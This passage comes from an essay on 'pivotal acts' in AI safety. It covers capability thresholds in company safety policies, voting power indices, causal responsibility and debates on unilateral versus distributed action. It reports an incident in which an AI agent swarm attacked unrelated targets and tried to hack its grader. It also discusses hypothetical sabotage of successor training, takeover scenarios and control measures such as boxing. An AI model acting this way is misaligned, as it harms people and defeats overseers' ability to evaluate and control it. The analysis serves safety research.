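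Critics also complained that Yudkowsky had assumed a sharp break between weak systems that are useless and strong ones that kill everyone. A defender replied that the argument doesn't depend on a break, because even if abilities grow smoothly, AI might become dangerous before it becomes useful enough. The defender suggested that critics name an act that an AI could carry out at a safe level of ability. That is a fair request, although failing to find an example doesn't prove that none exists.

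Paul Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) answers most of this argument. Christiano, an alignment researcher, expects AI to be useful for alignment research before it is catastrophically dangerous. It would start by generating ideas, finding problems with them and suggesting changes. He thinks that by the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it should also be able to greatly speed up alignment work. He doesn't think any one of its contributions has to be pivotal. He also rejects the argument about rehearsal, because he expects AI systems to train on small tasks with quick feedback and then combine those skills in large projects, at first alongside many people. He grants that this doesn't remove the problem, since AIs might fail to solve alignment just as people have.

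Some evidence now supports the order of events that Christiano expected. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July 2026 models were low. METR also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's warning threshold, roughly a doubling in the pace of AI progress. If so, AI contributed a great deal to research before it became catastrophically dangerous. The evidence is limited because the threshold measures progress in capabilities, and faster capabilities research also brings dangerous systems closer. If alignment research doesn't speed up at least as much, the useful period before they arrive could be short.

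Circumstances outside the AI can change both *U* and *D*. Better defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases would raise *D*. If governments limited advanced AI development to a handful of sites, *U* would fall, because the remaining work might only require a modest AI to monitor those sites. Yudkowsky doubts that governments would impose such limits, and thinks that an agreement among the big developers would only bring a delay unless progress in hardware and software stopped everywhere. Christiano agrees that strong restrictions would be an unusual political success, but gives them a much higher probability than Yudkowsky gives to humanity's survival.

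Yudkowsky's claim is most convincing if a company acts alone, by force, against rivals who are only months behind. It is much less convincing if others cooperate, or if several earlier AIs have already made people safer. The claim also can't apply to every act on Arbital's list, since people might enhance human intelligence without using a powerful AI.

### Abilities and effects in other definitions

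Several other terms for powerful AI can likewise be defined either by what a system can do or by what happens because of it. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the world. This definition concerns ability, since the holder doesn't have to use the power. It is also relative, because two evenly matched rivals can't both have such an advantage. The holder might be a company or government that controls an AI, in which case the AI itself may not decide how the advantage is used.

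Christiano points out that a laboratory with enough power to restrict the world's computers could also impose a new world order, and that existing states would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. The laboratory would have this power even if it meant well and intended to carry out only one limited act.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (Andrew Critch and David Krueger, 2020) calls an AI system or technology "prepotent" if deploying it would transform the earth at least as much as humanity has so far, and if people couldn't stop or reverse the transformation even if they all agreed to try. An AI that hasn't been deployed can qualify, because the definition concerns what would happen if it were. The AI doesn't need general intelligence either. A fairly stupid machine that spread everywhere and couldn't be removed would be prepotent.

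Prepotence resembles the power to cause an astronomically significant event, but the two can differ. For example, an AI that permanently prevented anyone from building superintelligence, but otherwise left the world as it was, would determine much of humanity's future without transforming the earth. It would be pivotal in the 2015 sense but probably not prepotent.

Transformative AI is a looser idea. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, described it in 2016 as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. This definition depends on the AI's effects, which needn't settle humanity's future. After another industrial revolution, extinction and a very good future could both still be possible.

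Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind took the opposite approach in *Levels of AGI* (2023), which ranks AI systems by how well they perform and how many kinds of task they can do. One of its principles is to focus on "potential, not deployment". A system qualifies for a level if it can demonstrably do the required tasks, even if nobody uses it. Requiring deployment would make a system's ranking depend on laws and public attitudes, and might encourage companies to release a system before it was safe.

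| Term | What has to be true | Can an unused AI qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive strategic advantage | its holder could dominate the world | yes, if the holder could put it to use |
| Prepotent AI | deployment would transform the earth and people couldn't stop it | yes |
| Transformative AI | it brings about a transition on the scale of the industrial revolution | not if the definition is literal |
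| Level of AGI | it performs well enough on enough tasks | yes |

A definition based on effects that have already happened identifies a pivotal AI too late to help prevent a catastrophe. A definition based on ability gives more warning, but it also covers systems that will never do anything important. A definition based on what would happen if the system were deployed falls between these two and is closest to what people want to know, but applying it requires a forecast.

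### Thresholds in company safety policies

AI companies already have to make this choice when they decide which models need stronger precautions. Anthropic published the first safety framework for this in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Anthropic's original policy defined capability levels and matched each with safeguards. Such frameworks have influenced laws in California, New York and the European Union.

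OpenAI similarly assesses whether a model reaches a threshold called "High" in areas such as AI self-improvement. In an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI concluded that neither of the models it was releasing had reached that threshold. It tested their capabilities at maximum reasoning effort to find the most the models could do, but tested for disallowed content at the lowest effort setting, which was closer to how most people would use them.

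Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has thresholds for "capability or usage". Its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons depends on the model's ability, specifically whether a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. Its threshold for misaligned AI also depends on the model's position. The test is whether the AI could plausibly carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe, for instance by interfering with the training of its successors. An AI with only moderate skill at acting independently and deceiving people can qualify if a company relies on it heavily and gives it extensive access to sensitive assets.

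That is close to Arbital's idea of an agent that could cause an astronomically significant event. But Arbital's advanced agent qualifies because of its cognitive capacity, while under Anthropic's policy a less capable AI can qualify because people have put it in a position to do great damage, much like the missile-warning program. This seems better, because a company can change an AI's access more easily than its intelligence.

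Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research includes all three ways of calling an agent pivotal, although crossing it wouldn't in itself settle humanity's future. Models meet it if they *could* replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic also counts it as met if the company observes or expects a doubling of AI progress that plausibly has a lot to do with automated research and looks likely to lead to still faster progress.

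The doubling refers to the rate of progress, not to each researcher's output. Suppose computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, multiplying the total by about 81. Anthropic clarified its definition in April 2026, after readers found the previous version unclear.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. In its stock market filing, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the company based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" instead of on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, in the documentation for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had written that it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both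 statements can be true, because the documentation is about a single model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading, so Anthropic could meet the threshold without any existing model meeting it.

Anthropic had good reason to use expectations, because benchmark scores improve only after the research behind them has taken place. In October it had warned investors that it might not notice a major acceleration until afterwards, and in November it added that this had already happened. In its August risk report, the company said that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR, which had access to the unredacted version, calculated from its figures that the factor was 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models hadn't yet crossed the threshold in July, but a measured value so close to two leaves little time to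 prepare for the next models.

Outsiders will find it hard to check a verdict based on expectations. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because publishing it could help other developers move faster. The evidence METR couldn't share included forecasts for future models. Zinner adds that the filing doesn't identify the future models or give Anthropic's expectations of when they will arrive or how much they will speed up its research.

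## Deriving an agent's pivotality from its possible actions

An AI can be powerful enough to settle humanity's future and still make little difference, because another AI might have done the same thing if the first hadn't. Whether an agent is pivotal therefore depends on both what it can do and what everybody else does. Psychologists who study group work use the word this way. Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012), in *Finding fault*, call an agent pivotal if she could have changed the group's outcome by acting differently. Voting theorists have turned a similar idea into a score.

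### Swings and power indices

Suppose parties A, B and C hold 50, 49 and 1 of a council's 100 votes, and a proposal needs 51 to pass. If A supports a proposal and B opposes it, C's vote decides the outcome. Voting theorists call this a swing for C. A voter has a swing whenever a proposal's other supporters would win with that voter's support and lose without it. *Voting Power* (Napel, 2017), a handbook chapter on measuring influence over collective decisions, calls a voter with a swing pivotal.

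The Penrose-Banzhaf index, or Banzhaf index for short, turns swings into a score for the voter:

Banzhaf index = number of the voter's swings / 2ⁿ⁻¹

Here *n* is the number of voters, and 2ⁿ⁻¹ is the number of groups of supporters that the others could form. With three parties there are four such groups, including the empty one.

| Party | Votes | Supporters it can turn from losing to winning | Banzhaf index | Shapley-Shubik index |
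|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | B alone, C alone, B and C together | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| B | 49 | A alone | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| C | 1 | A alone | 1/4 | 1/6 |

B has 49 times as many votes as C but is no more pivotal, because each can win only with A's help and A needs only one of them. Napel's own example has three parties with 48%, 37% and 15% of the votes. Any two of them make a majority, so all three have equal power.

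The last column gives the Shapley-Shubik index, which is calculated as if the parties joined a coalition one at a time in random order. The pivotal party is the one whose arrival first produces a majority. A is pivotal in four of the six possible orders, and B and C in one each. The order matters partly because the last supporter a proposal needs is in a good position to demand concessions.

Both indices give the probability that a voter will be decisive, but under different assumptions about how the others vote. The Banzhaf index treats each vote as an independent coin toss. The Shapley-Shubik index fits cases where some proposals are more popular with everybody than others, so votes tend to go the same way. The two indices can give very different results. In the UN Security Council, a resolution needs nine of the 15 votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members. If nobody abstains,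 a permanent member has about 10 times as much power as an elected one by the Banzhaf index, and about 105 times as much by the Shapley-Shubik index.

Neither index uses information about what the voters want. Napel explains that this omission is deliberate, because the indices are for judging voting rules before anyone knows which issues will come up. They can be a poor guide to a particular decision. For example, if A and B always vote opposite ways, C decides the outcome whenever A votes yes. If A votes yes half the time, C is decisive half the time, twice its Banzhaf index.

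A voter can also get the outcome it wants without being pivotal. Under the Banzhaf assumptions, even a voter with no swings is on the winning side half the time.

### Two AI projects that can do the same thing

Napel's chapter is about voting, so applying its ideas to AI projects extends the theory. Suppose two projects can each attempt the same pivotal act, and each would succeed with probability 0.9, independently of the other. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.99. Removing either project lowers this chance by only 0.09, to 0.9.

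Suppose two projects each have an AI with a 90% chance of carrying out an act that would raise humanity's chance of a good future from 10% to 90%. Losing one project would lower humanity's chance by only 7.2 percentage points, because each AI matters only in the unlikely case that the other fails. Losing both would lower it by 79.2 points. A highly capable agent may therefore be barely pivotal when another agent could do the same thing.

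When one success is enough and the projects are independent, a project's contribution is its own chance of success multiplied by the chance that all the others fail. Suppose two projects each have a 0.9 chance of success, and one improves to 0.99. Its contribution rises only slightly, from 0.09 to 0.099, but the other project's contribution falls from 0.09 to 0.009. An AI can therefore lose most of its pivotality because another project improves.

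The result also depends on how the projects fit together:

| Arrangement | Chance of success with both | With only one | Difference one project makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One success is enough, and the projects are independent | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| One success is enough, but they always succeed or fail together | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Both must succeed, and the projects are independent | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |

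The second arrangement could arise if both projects rely on the same alignment method, since a flaw in the method would ruin both. The third could arise if one project designs a brain scanner and only the other can build it. An AI with a 90% chance of doing its part can therefore be useless as a backup or almost indispensable as a partner.

The same arithmetic applies to disasters, which is why cancelling a dangerous AI achieves so little if a rival will probably build it anyway.

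A power index adapted to this case would give each project a score of 0.495, the average of the 0.9 it adds if the other project doesn't exist and the 0.09 it adds if the other does. The two scores add up to the total of 0.99, so they are a sensible way to share credit for it. But anyone who knows that both projects exist and is deciding whether to close one should use 0.09.

### When each of several agents did enough

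There is an 81% chance that both projects succeed. In that case neither made a difference, yet it would be odd to say that neither saved the world. Philosophers call such an outcome overdetermined.

*Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* (Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2013) illustrates the problem with a police siege in London. Three marksmen shot an armed barrister, and any one of the three wounds would have killed him. He would therefore have died even if any one of the marksmen had not fired. If a cause has to be something without which the outcome wouldn't have happened, none of the marksmen caused his death.

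The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl avoid this result by letting some of the other facts vary. A marksman's shot counts as a cause because it would have been pivotal if the other two had held their fire. Hana Chockler and Halpern then turned the idea into a degree of causal responsibility:

responsibility = 1 / (1 + *N*)

*N* is the smallest number of changes to the situation that would make the agent pivotal. Each marksman scores 1/3, because two others would have had to hold their fire. If a committee elects someone by 11 votes to 0, five other members would have to switch sides before a given member's vote mattered, so each member scores 1/6. If the vote is 6 to 5, each of the six winners is already pivotal and scores 1. The scores needn't add up to 1, and they don't measure blame, since the marksmen have positive scores even though an inquest found that they had fired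 lawfully.

If both AI projects carry out the rescue, each scores 1/2. Two companies that release equally deadly AIs on the same day also score 1/2 each. The score seems a fair description of what each company did, but it is a bad guide to prevention, because stopping only one of them would have saved nobody.

### Importance before and after the event

Lagnado and colleagues also tested how people make such judgments. They distinguish *criticality*, which is how important a person's contribution seems before anyone has acted, from *pivotality*, which is whether the contribution made the difference. A goalkeeper may seem highly critical before a match but turn out not to be pivotal because they never touch the ball.

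Forty people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, learned about a game show in which each player had to click on a moving dot a certain number of times. Some teams needed only one successful player, some needed everybody to succeed, and others had mixed rules. The participants first rated how critical player A was under eight different rules. They then saw sets of results and rated how responsible A was for each.

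Participants' ratings depended on both how close A was to being pivotal and how critical A had been beforehand. When the rule stayed the same, the average rating was 48 out of 100 if two other players' results would have had to change to make A pivotal, and 58 if one would have. In two cases where A was already pivotal, the averages were 82 and 90. When A was equally far from pivotal, participants gave higher ratings if A had been more critical beforehand, for example 66 instead of 25.

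Criticality sometimes outweighed pivotality. In one comparison, all four players failed, and participants held A more responsible when the team had needed four successes than when it had needed one. Yet A's success would have changed the result only when one was needed, so A was pivotal only in that case. A model that combined criticality with distance from pivotality had a correlation of 0.90 with participants' ratings, compared with 0.77 for distance from pivotality alone and 0.67 for criticality alone.

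The participants' idea of criticality differed from the one behind the Banzhaf index. If every player is equally likely to succeed or fail, A's Banzhaf index is the chance that A's result will decide the game. In a team of two, that chance is 1/2 whether the team needs one success or two, but the participants thought A much more critical when the team needed both. Their ratings had a correlation of only 0.62 with the chance of being decisive, compared with 0.97 for a simple rule. The rule counts a player as fully critical if the team can't win without them, and divides full criticality among players who can stand in for one another.

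Gerstenberg, Lagnado and Zultan (2023), in *Making a positive difference*, found a case where that rule fails. They asked 40 people online about quiz teams that win if A answers correctly or if B and C both do. The rule gives all three players the same score, but participants gave A an average of 17.2 out of 20 and B an average of 12.0.

In a second experiment, 70 first-year students at University College London judged how critical players were in 24 teams after learning how often each player had succeeded in practice. The researchers compared several models of criticality, and the one they call the credit model best fitted the judgments of 50 students. This model defines a player's criticality as the probability, given that the team wins, that it would have lost if that player had failed. A player whose success the team needs always scores 1, however unskilled. A player with possible substitutes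 scores higher if they are skilled and lower if their substitutes are.

In the example of the two AI projects, the credit model gives each a score of 0.09/0.99, or about 9%. But the students' judgments differed from the model's scores in this kind of case. When any one of three players can win the game for the team, the model's score for each player falls from 0.22 to 0.06 as all three players' success rates rise from 30% to 70%, because skilled players make one another redundant. The students thought players on the 30% and 70% teams were about equally critical. If people think about AI in the same way, they will tend to overrate how pivotal capable systems are when those systems have capable substitutes.

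The credit model ignores losses, much as "pivotal act" has excluded disasters since 2021. Gerstenberg and colleagues caution that their participants may have taken the question to be about winning. Their experiments also covered only teams of two to four players, who each acted once and, unlike AI companies, couldn't affect one another. *Responsibility for influencing others* (Hu, Gerstenberg and Wu, 2026) reports three experiments in which people assigned more responsibility to those who could influence the rest of the group, and more again if the influencers knew about their potential impact.

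### Changing the action or removing the agent

Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado's definition keeps the agent and changes what she does, whereas the calculation for the two AI projects removes one of the agents. The choice between these methods rarely matters in a simple yes-or-no vote, because a proposal loses the same number of votes whether a supporter votes no or stays at home. But it can change whether an AI counts as pivotal.

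Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, remove the agent. They wanted to make even a powerful AI with a careless goal safe by giving it a reason to change the world very little. The AI's overall score is

*U* = *u* − *μR*

where *u* measures success at its task, *R* is a penalty for its impact on the world, and *μ* sets the weight of the penalty. To calculate the impact, they compare the world in which the AI is on with one in which nobody ever managed to switch it on.

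This comparison requires a believable way for the AI to have stayed off. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine the start signal passing through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. Such a fluke would reveal little about the rest of the world. If the makers had cancelled the AI because of a war, the comparison would mix the effects of the AI with those of the war. Armstrong and Levinstein use ordinary conditional probabilities for simplicity but mention counterfactual suppositions, of which Greaves's imaging is one kind, as a possible alternative.

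In one version of the penalty, the AI considers a large collection of goals that people might have and checks how much its being on changes the expected success of each. If the collection contains only one goal, the value *V* of humanity's future, the same comparison measures how pivotal the AI is:

difference the agent makes = E[*V*, AI on] − E[*V*, AI off]

Impact in Armstrong and Levinstein's sense is broader than pivotality. Another version of their penalty tracks a huge number of unrelated facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. An AI that scrambled these would have a high impact, but it needn't be pivotal.

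The two baselines can give different results for a near miss like the one described earlier, in which a crisis cuts the chance of a good future from 80% to 20% and somebody then restores it. Suppose launching an AI caused the crisis, and the same AI negotiated the settlement that ended it. The settlement is worth 60 percentage points compared with the AI doing nothing during the crisis, but the AI has made no overall difference compared with never having been switched on.

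| Case | Change the action | Remove the agent |
|---|---|---|
| An AI causes a crisis and then ends it | large difference | no difference |
| A paperclip maximizer takes over with nanotechnology, but would otherwise have used engineered diseases | no difference | large difference |
| Rivals stay closed because they know a running AI could shut them down, so it never has to act | no difference | large difference |

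In the paperclip case, the result also depends on which alternative action one considers. Humanity would still have lost if the AI had used diseases, but would have survived if the AI had done nothing, though a paperclip maximizer wouldn't have chosen that. Armstrong and Levinstein want to rule out the effect in the last case. They suggest sealing the AI in a box so that nobody outside can tell whether it is on. It could then affect the world only through its decisions, not its mere existence.

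The right baseline depends on the decision being made. Someone choosing what to do with an AI they already have should compare its possible actions, so during the crisis the AI's owners should certainly let it negotiate. For deciding whether to build or run an AI, the comparison should be between the world with it and the world without it, which gave no reason to launch this one.

Hindsight can make an action look pivotal even if the agent isn't, as in Greaves's example of a kindness at the roadside. In Armstrong and Levinstein's version, an AI serves an unpredictable voter apricots instead of biscuits on the day of a very close election, which helps to change his vote and the result. They don't count the AI as having a high impact, because many other trivial things could also have changed the result.

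Removing an agent also raises the question of what would take its place. Armstrong and Levinstein note that if their AI failed to start, its makers would probably try again. The world without the AI would then have one a few minutes later, unless the comparison rules out further attempts.

In *If not me, then who?*, Wu and Gerstenberg (2024) compare people by how hard they would be to replace. They imagine a village with four carpenters, four blacksmiths and two tailors, where building a ship takes one person from each trade. The three who build a particular ship are equally necessary, but the tailor is the hardest to replace. Their model therefore gives the tailor the most responsibility, and it predicted people's judgments well across three experiments. Each experiment had 50 participants in a version about people and 50 in a version about physical objects. In *Corrigendum to 'If not me,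 then who?'*, Wu and Gerstenberg acknowledge that they didn't assign participants to the two versions at random, although they had first stated that they did.

The two AI projects are even less pivotal if a project that closes would be replaced. Suppose one closes, and its staff and chips go to a new project with a 50% chance of success. The overall chance of success falls from 0.99 to 0.95, a drop of 0.04 instead of the 0.09 drop without a replacement. If the new project is as good as the old one, the overall chance doesn't change. An AI developer could use this argument as an excuse, since people often defend harmful conduct by saying that somebody else would do it anyway. This may be true for a particular developer, but it depends on the replacement's abilities, which have to be checked.

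Finally, whether an agent counts as pivotal depends on which other agents are assumed to be active. Armstrong and Levinstein describe two AIs, Alice and Bob, that could save the earth from an asteroid by aiming a laser. Alice supplies one coordinate and Bob the other, and the laser misses unless both are correct. Each AI's impact penalty applies only to worlds where the other is switched off. In those worlds the laser misses whatever the AI does, so the penalty gives it no reason to withhold the right coordinate. Both are in fact on, and they deflect the asteroid. In voting terms, Alice has a swing only if Bob is on. Removing her from the actual world would let the asteroid hit, even though she calculates that she has almost no impact.

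## Whether a pivotal change needs a single act by a single agent

Two agents, Alice and Bob, could save the earth together even if neither could do it alone. Real plans for ending the acute risk period would involve many more parties, but people who talk about pivotal acts often picture one company with one AI. Since 2022, critics have disputed whether humanity needs a pivotal act of this kind.

### Whose act it is

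Even with one company and one AI, it can be hard to say who acted. If an obedient AI uploads fifty researchers because its operators told it to, the operators made the decisive choice. But suppose they only asked how to end the acute risk period, and the AI came up with the uploads, designed the scanner and planned everything else. The operators then contributed little more than their approval.

The value of that approval depends on whether the operators can judge the plan. Yudkowsky argued that people couldn't verify an AI's proposal for a pivotal act. If so, the operators are just trusting the AI, which has in effect made the decision. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano calls this claim probably wrong, because in virtually every field it is much easier to check a solution than to find one. If Christiano is right, operators could reject a bad plan even if they couldn't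 write a good one themselves, and the act would be partly theirs.

A company with an AI adviser might also change its mind about whether to act at all. A commenter on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, a June 2022 post by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, argued that this makes the company's initial attitude largely irrelevant. In the commenter's view, an aligned AI that acts on its own initiative will do whatever is best, alone or with others. If the AI waits for instructions, the company will ask it what to do, and the AI will talk it into or out of acting unilaterally. Rivals can predict this, so the commenter didn't expect a company's original intentions to affect how hard they race.

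This assumes a lot about the AI. Arbital's uploading AI isn't allowed to model human minds in any detail, so it could hardly advise on how foreign governments would react. A better adviser would still need somebody's values to work from, and the best plan for a company may not be best for everyone else. The argument also applies only once the AI exists. Another commenter replied that the world might have changed by then, so that nobody builds an autonomous AGI until alignment is solved. The first commenter accepted this possibility but thought a Manhattan Project for alignment had a much better chance.

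It can also be unclear what counts as one AI. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, tried to hack the system that was grading them, and sacrificed themselves for the group's success. The damage was minimal, but Amodei worried that in 6–12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. No single member of that swarm would be pivotal, since the others could replace it. It makes more sense to treat the swarm as the agent, as people treat a company with thousands of employees as one actor.

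### Critch's case against planning a unilateral act

By "pivotal act", Critch means a single, large act by one "agent-like entity" that is enough to move humanity from a dangerous path to a safer one. The entity can be a person, an institution such as a company, or an AI system. He agrees that humanity needs a pivotal change but doesn't want anyone to seek all of it from one such entity.

Critch's first post on the subject, *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), is about companies that plan to use AGI to forcibly shut down every other AGI project. They might hack into rivals' computers, send tiny robots to destroy hardware, flood the media with campaigns to close rivals by legal means, or make threats. He argues that such a plan does harm long before anybody carries it out.

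The company will first have trouble hiring, because it needs people who will accept a hostile stance towards the rest of the world, and other institutions won't want to work with such a team. As the team grows, its members will start to distrust one another, especially when new recruits have more conventional opinions. If the company eventually gets a powerful AI, its staff will feel pressure to use it before competitors can defend themselves. People who leave will spread news of the plan, and rivals will learn that the company is willing to invade their property. Out of fear, those rivals will race harder and take more risks.

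A plan could do more harm than good even if the planned act would be pivotal. To use invented numbers, suppose humanity has a 10% chance of a good future, and the act would raise it to 90%, but the company has only a 5% chance of being able to carry it out. If the plan alarms rivals so much that humanity's chance falls to 5% whenever the act doesn't happen, the overall chance is 9.25%, slightly worse than with no plan. If the alarm lowers it only to 8%, the overall chance is 12.1%, and the plan is worth having. Critch doesn't estimate these probabilities, so his argument shows that the plan does some harm, but not that the harm outweighs the benefit.

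Critch also examines the reasoning behind such plans. The first premise is that AGI could cause human extinction. The second is that if the first group to build a safe AGI allows other projects to continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe one. The conclusion is that the first group should use its AGI to destroy everyone else's hardware. Critch accepts both premises, except that he would replace "the group allows" with "the world allows" in the second. He says the conclusion doesn't follow because the group needn't do everything itself. Before it has AGI, it will probably develop other surprising capabilities, which it can demonstrate to influential outsiders who didn't believe in the danger. Those outsiders can then help regulate the technology.

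Critch accepts force in some cases. He thinks humanity should develop devices that can destroy hardware in an emergency, for example with non-nuclear electromagnetic pulses if an AGI leaks onto the internet, but he doesn't want AGI developers to be the ones planning to build them.

One commenter answered that "Humanity should do X" isn't a plan. People who talk about pivotal acts usually imagine a world where few institutions care about the danger, so telling them that this is the UN's job doesn't help if they can't get the UN to care. On this view, they disagree with Critch because they are more pessimistic about whether evidence will move governments, not because they are making a logical mistake.

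Another commenter described a trade-off between technical and political ability, in which a shortage of one increases the need for the other. Someone who could build an aligned superintelligence in a basement wouldn't need any political skill, and someone who ruled the world wouldn't need any technical skill. Neither case is plausible, so a realistic strategy needs some of both. Critch liked this idea. The choice between persuasion and force is also less stark on this view, since a company might need both a fairly powerful AI and the cooperation of several governments.

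### The "AI immune system"

Critch's second post gives an example of a pivotal change that many actors could bring about. In it, the whole internet, including satellites and household devices, becomes much more secure and gains a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters that physically shut down any equipment that seems to be running rogue AI agents. He calls this an "AI immune system" and asks readers to assume for the sake of argument that it would be enough to make humanity safe, though he admits it needs many more details.

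| Critch's term | What it means in the example |
|---|---|
| Pivotal outcome | the immune system exists, whoever built it |
| Pivotal act | one institution imposes the whole system |
| Pivotal process | several states and companies separately design, build and install parts of it |

Critch argues that a pivotal process is safer than a pivotal act because it changes the world piece by piece. He also thinks it is easier in some ways, since nobody has to recruit people who think like villains or repeatedly alarm rivals. He doesn't predict that such a process will succeed, and he accepts that coordinating many actors is usually harder than acting alone.

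A change that relies on several agents gets harder to bring about as more of them have to take part. Suppose ten countries each have a 90% chance of joining a system, independently of one another. The system has only a 35% chance of working if it needs all ten, but a 93% chance if any eight are enough. If eight are enough and nine join, no single country is decisive, because the system would work without any one of them, but their combined effect can still be pivotal.

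A process can also contain an indispensable act. If the system needs all ten countries, any of them can block it by refusing, although none can build it alone. Critch's definition excludes only a single act that is *sufficient*, so one government's signature could be the most important event in a pivotal process.

Yudkowsky replied that the example sounds mild only because it is vague. He asked how the "world global dictatorship" operating the emitters would monitor every computer, what violence it would use against countries that refused, and whether AI drones would kill political leaders who opposed the plan. He wrote that he had talked about burning all GPUs to be frank about how frightening such things are, and that nobody could tell whether Critch had a less frightening proposal until Critch made a more specific one.

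Another commenter thought that non-nuclear pulse weapons still rely on explosives, so a false alarm could mean firing something like a missile, possibly into another country. The same commenter was more optimistic about security, because engineers can already make simple systems extremely hard to hack by using fixed software, very limited connections, and several separate computers that vote on each result. A third commenter doubted that this would help, because a system that recognises rogue AI would have to process complicated information from the outside world and accept regular updates, and both would give a superhuman hacker a way in.

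Yudkowsky's objection is a good objection to this example. Critch originally wrote about "legitimate" global regulation, but changed the wording to refer to "consensual actors" after a reader said that "legitimate" blends different objections together. But a country that refuses to let anyone monitor its computers hasn't consented, and an immune system that leaves that country alone is incomplete. The coercion remains even if many actors divide the work. At most, dividing it makes the coercion more acceptable to those who take part, and perhaps limits how much power any one of them gains.

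### Whether excluding acts narrows the options

Bensinger welcomed the idea of pivotal processes but objected to shunning pivotal acts, or anyone who spoke well of them. He suggested a pivotal act less destructive than melting GPUs: using AGI to create thousands of fast-running uploads of the best thinkers, who could monitor the world's AGI projects and intervene locally before anything dangerous happened. He worried that insisting on processes would favour complicated plans, whose many steps and participants make flaws harder to spot and cause delays.

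He also distinguished two meanings of "safer". An action can be safer because it is less likely to *cause* a bad outcome, or because it is less likely to be *followed* by one. When the US Food and Drug Administration blocked Covid tests early in the pandemic, it reduced the risk that a test would harm someone, but the lack of testing did much more harm. Similarly, a careful AGI project that gives up on pivotal acts becomes less likely to destroy the world, but a careless project may still do so.

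Bensinger argued that Critch should support discussion of pivotal acts even if he thought they would probably be unnecessary. If there were a 10% chance that humanity needed one, making the subject shameful might slightly improve the odds in the other 90% of cases, but it would leave everyone unprepared in the 10% where an act was the only way to survive.

Another participant thought the concept was already narrowing people's options. Looking for one act with enormous consequences makes it hard to consider many small shifts that might move the world to a better equilibrium, such as a process that gets 20% of AI developers per year to take safety seriously. This resembles the earlier argument about whether small safeguards add up, but the example raises another difficulty. Suppose twenty developers are careless, and each year a fifth of those remaining become careful. After ten years, only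 about two are left. The process has removed nearly 90% of the danger if each careless developer adds a little, but it has achieved almost nothing if any one of them is certain to destroy the world.

The participant traced the disagreement to assumptions about continuity. People at MIRI tend to expect sudden jumps in AI systems' abilities, and they also place most of their hope in sudden changes for the better. The participant suspected that people hold both views because a general taste for discontinuity shapes which arguments they find, and so doubted that the debate would settle much.

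Bensinger denied holding any such general belief. He expects a jump because AGI is an invention, and inventions go from not working to working, and because general intelligence is useful for so many things. A machine that can multiply two-digit and four-digit numbers can probably multiply three-digit ones too. Similarly, he thinks it is easier to build an AI that excels at physics and can learn some chemistry than one that excels at physics and can never do chemistry. If abilities arrive together, people may have to act quickly. He compared a pivotal act to a specific key for a specific lock and rejected the idea that it is a desperate gamble.

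His explanation weakens the charge of a general bias, but a jump in AI abilities doesn't by itself mean that the remedy must be a single act. Governments could agree in advance on what to do when the jump comes. Whether they would is a political question that can't be settled by analogy with multiplication.

The two ended closer to agreement than they began. The other participant put the chance that a planned pivotal act would be the solution at about 2–5%. Bensinger gave the same range for the chance that, if the future is saved, a pivotal process is what saves it. He also suggested that each side publicly encourage people to take the other's idea seriously.

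Christiano rejects the search for pivotal acts more completely. He lists several ways aligned AI systems could reduce the danger from unaligned ones. They could advance alignment research, demonstrate the risk convincingly, and use up the "free energy" that an unaligned AI might otherwise exploit to grow explosively, for instance by finding security flaws or profitable opportunities before it does. He thinks looking for a single decisive act gives people an unrealistic picture of the future and of what AI labs should do.

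The parts of Critch's immune system belong to one design, and somebody has to coordinate them, whereas Christiano's contributions need no common plan. Many of these contributions are useful or profitable in their own right, which makes them more likely to happen. But without a common plan, nobody is responsible for checking whether they are enough.

### Losing control without a decisive act

The same question arises for disasters. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes "sudden loss of control", in which a single AI agent competently takes actions that lead to catastrophe. The AI need not intend the catastrophe, but it must be able to make and carry out the plans that cause it. In the paper's fictional scenario, a superintelligent AI creates bioweapons and builds drones. Most of the safeguards apply before the AI exists, such as halting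 development when models approach dangerous levels of automated research.

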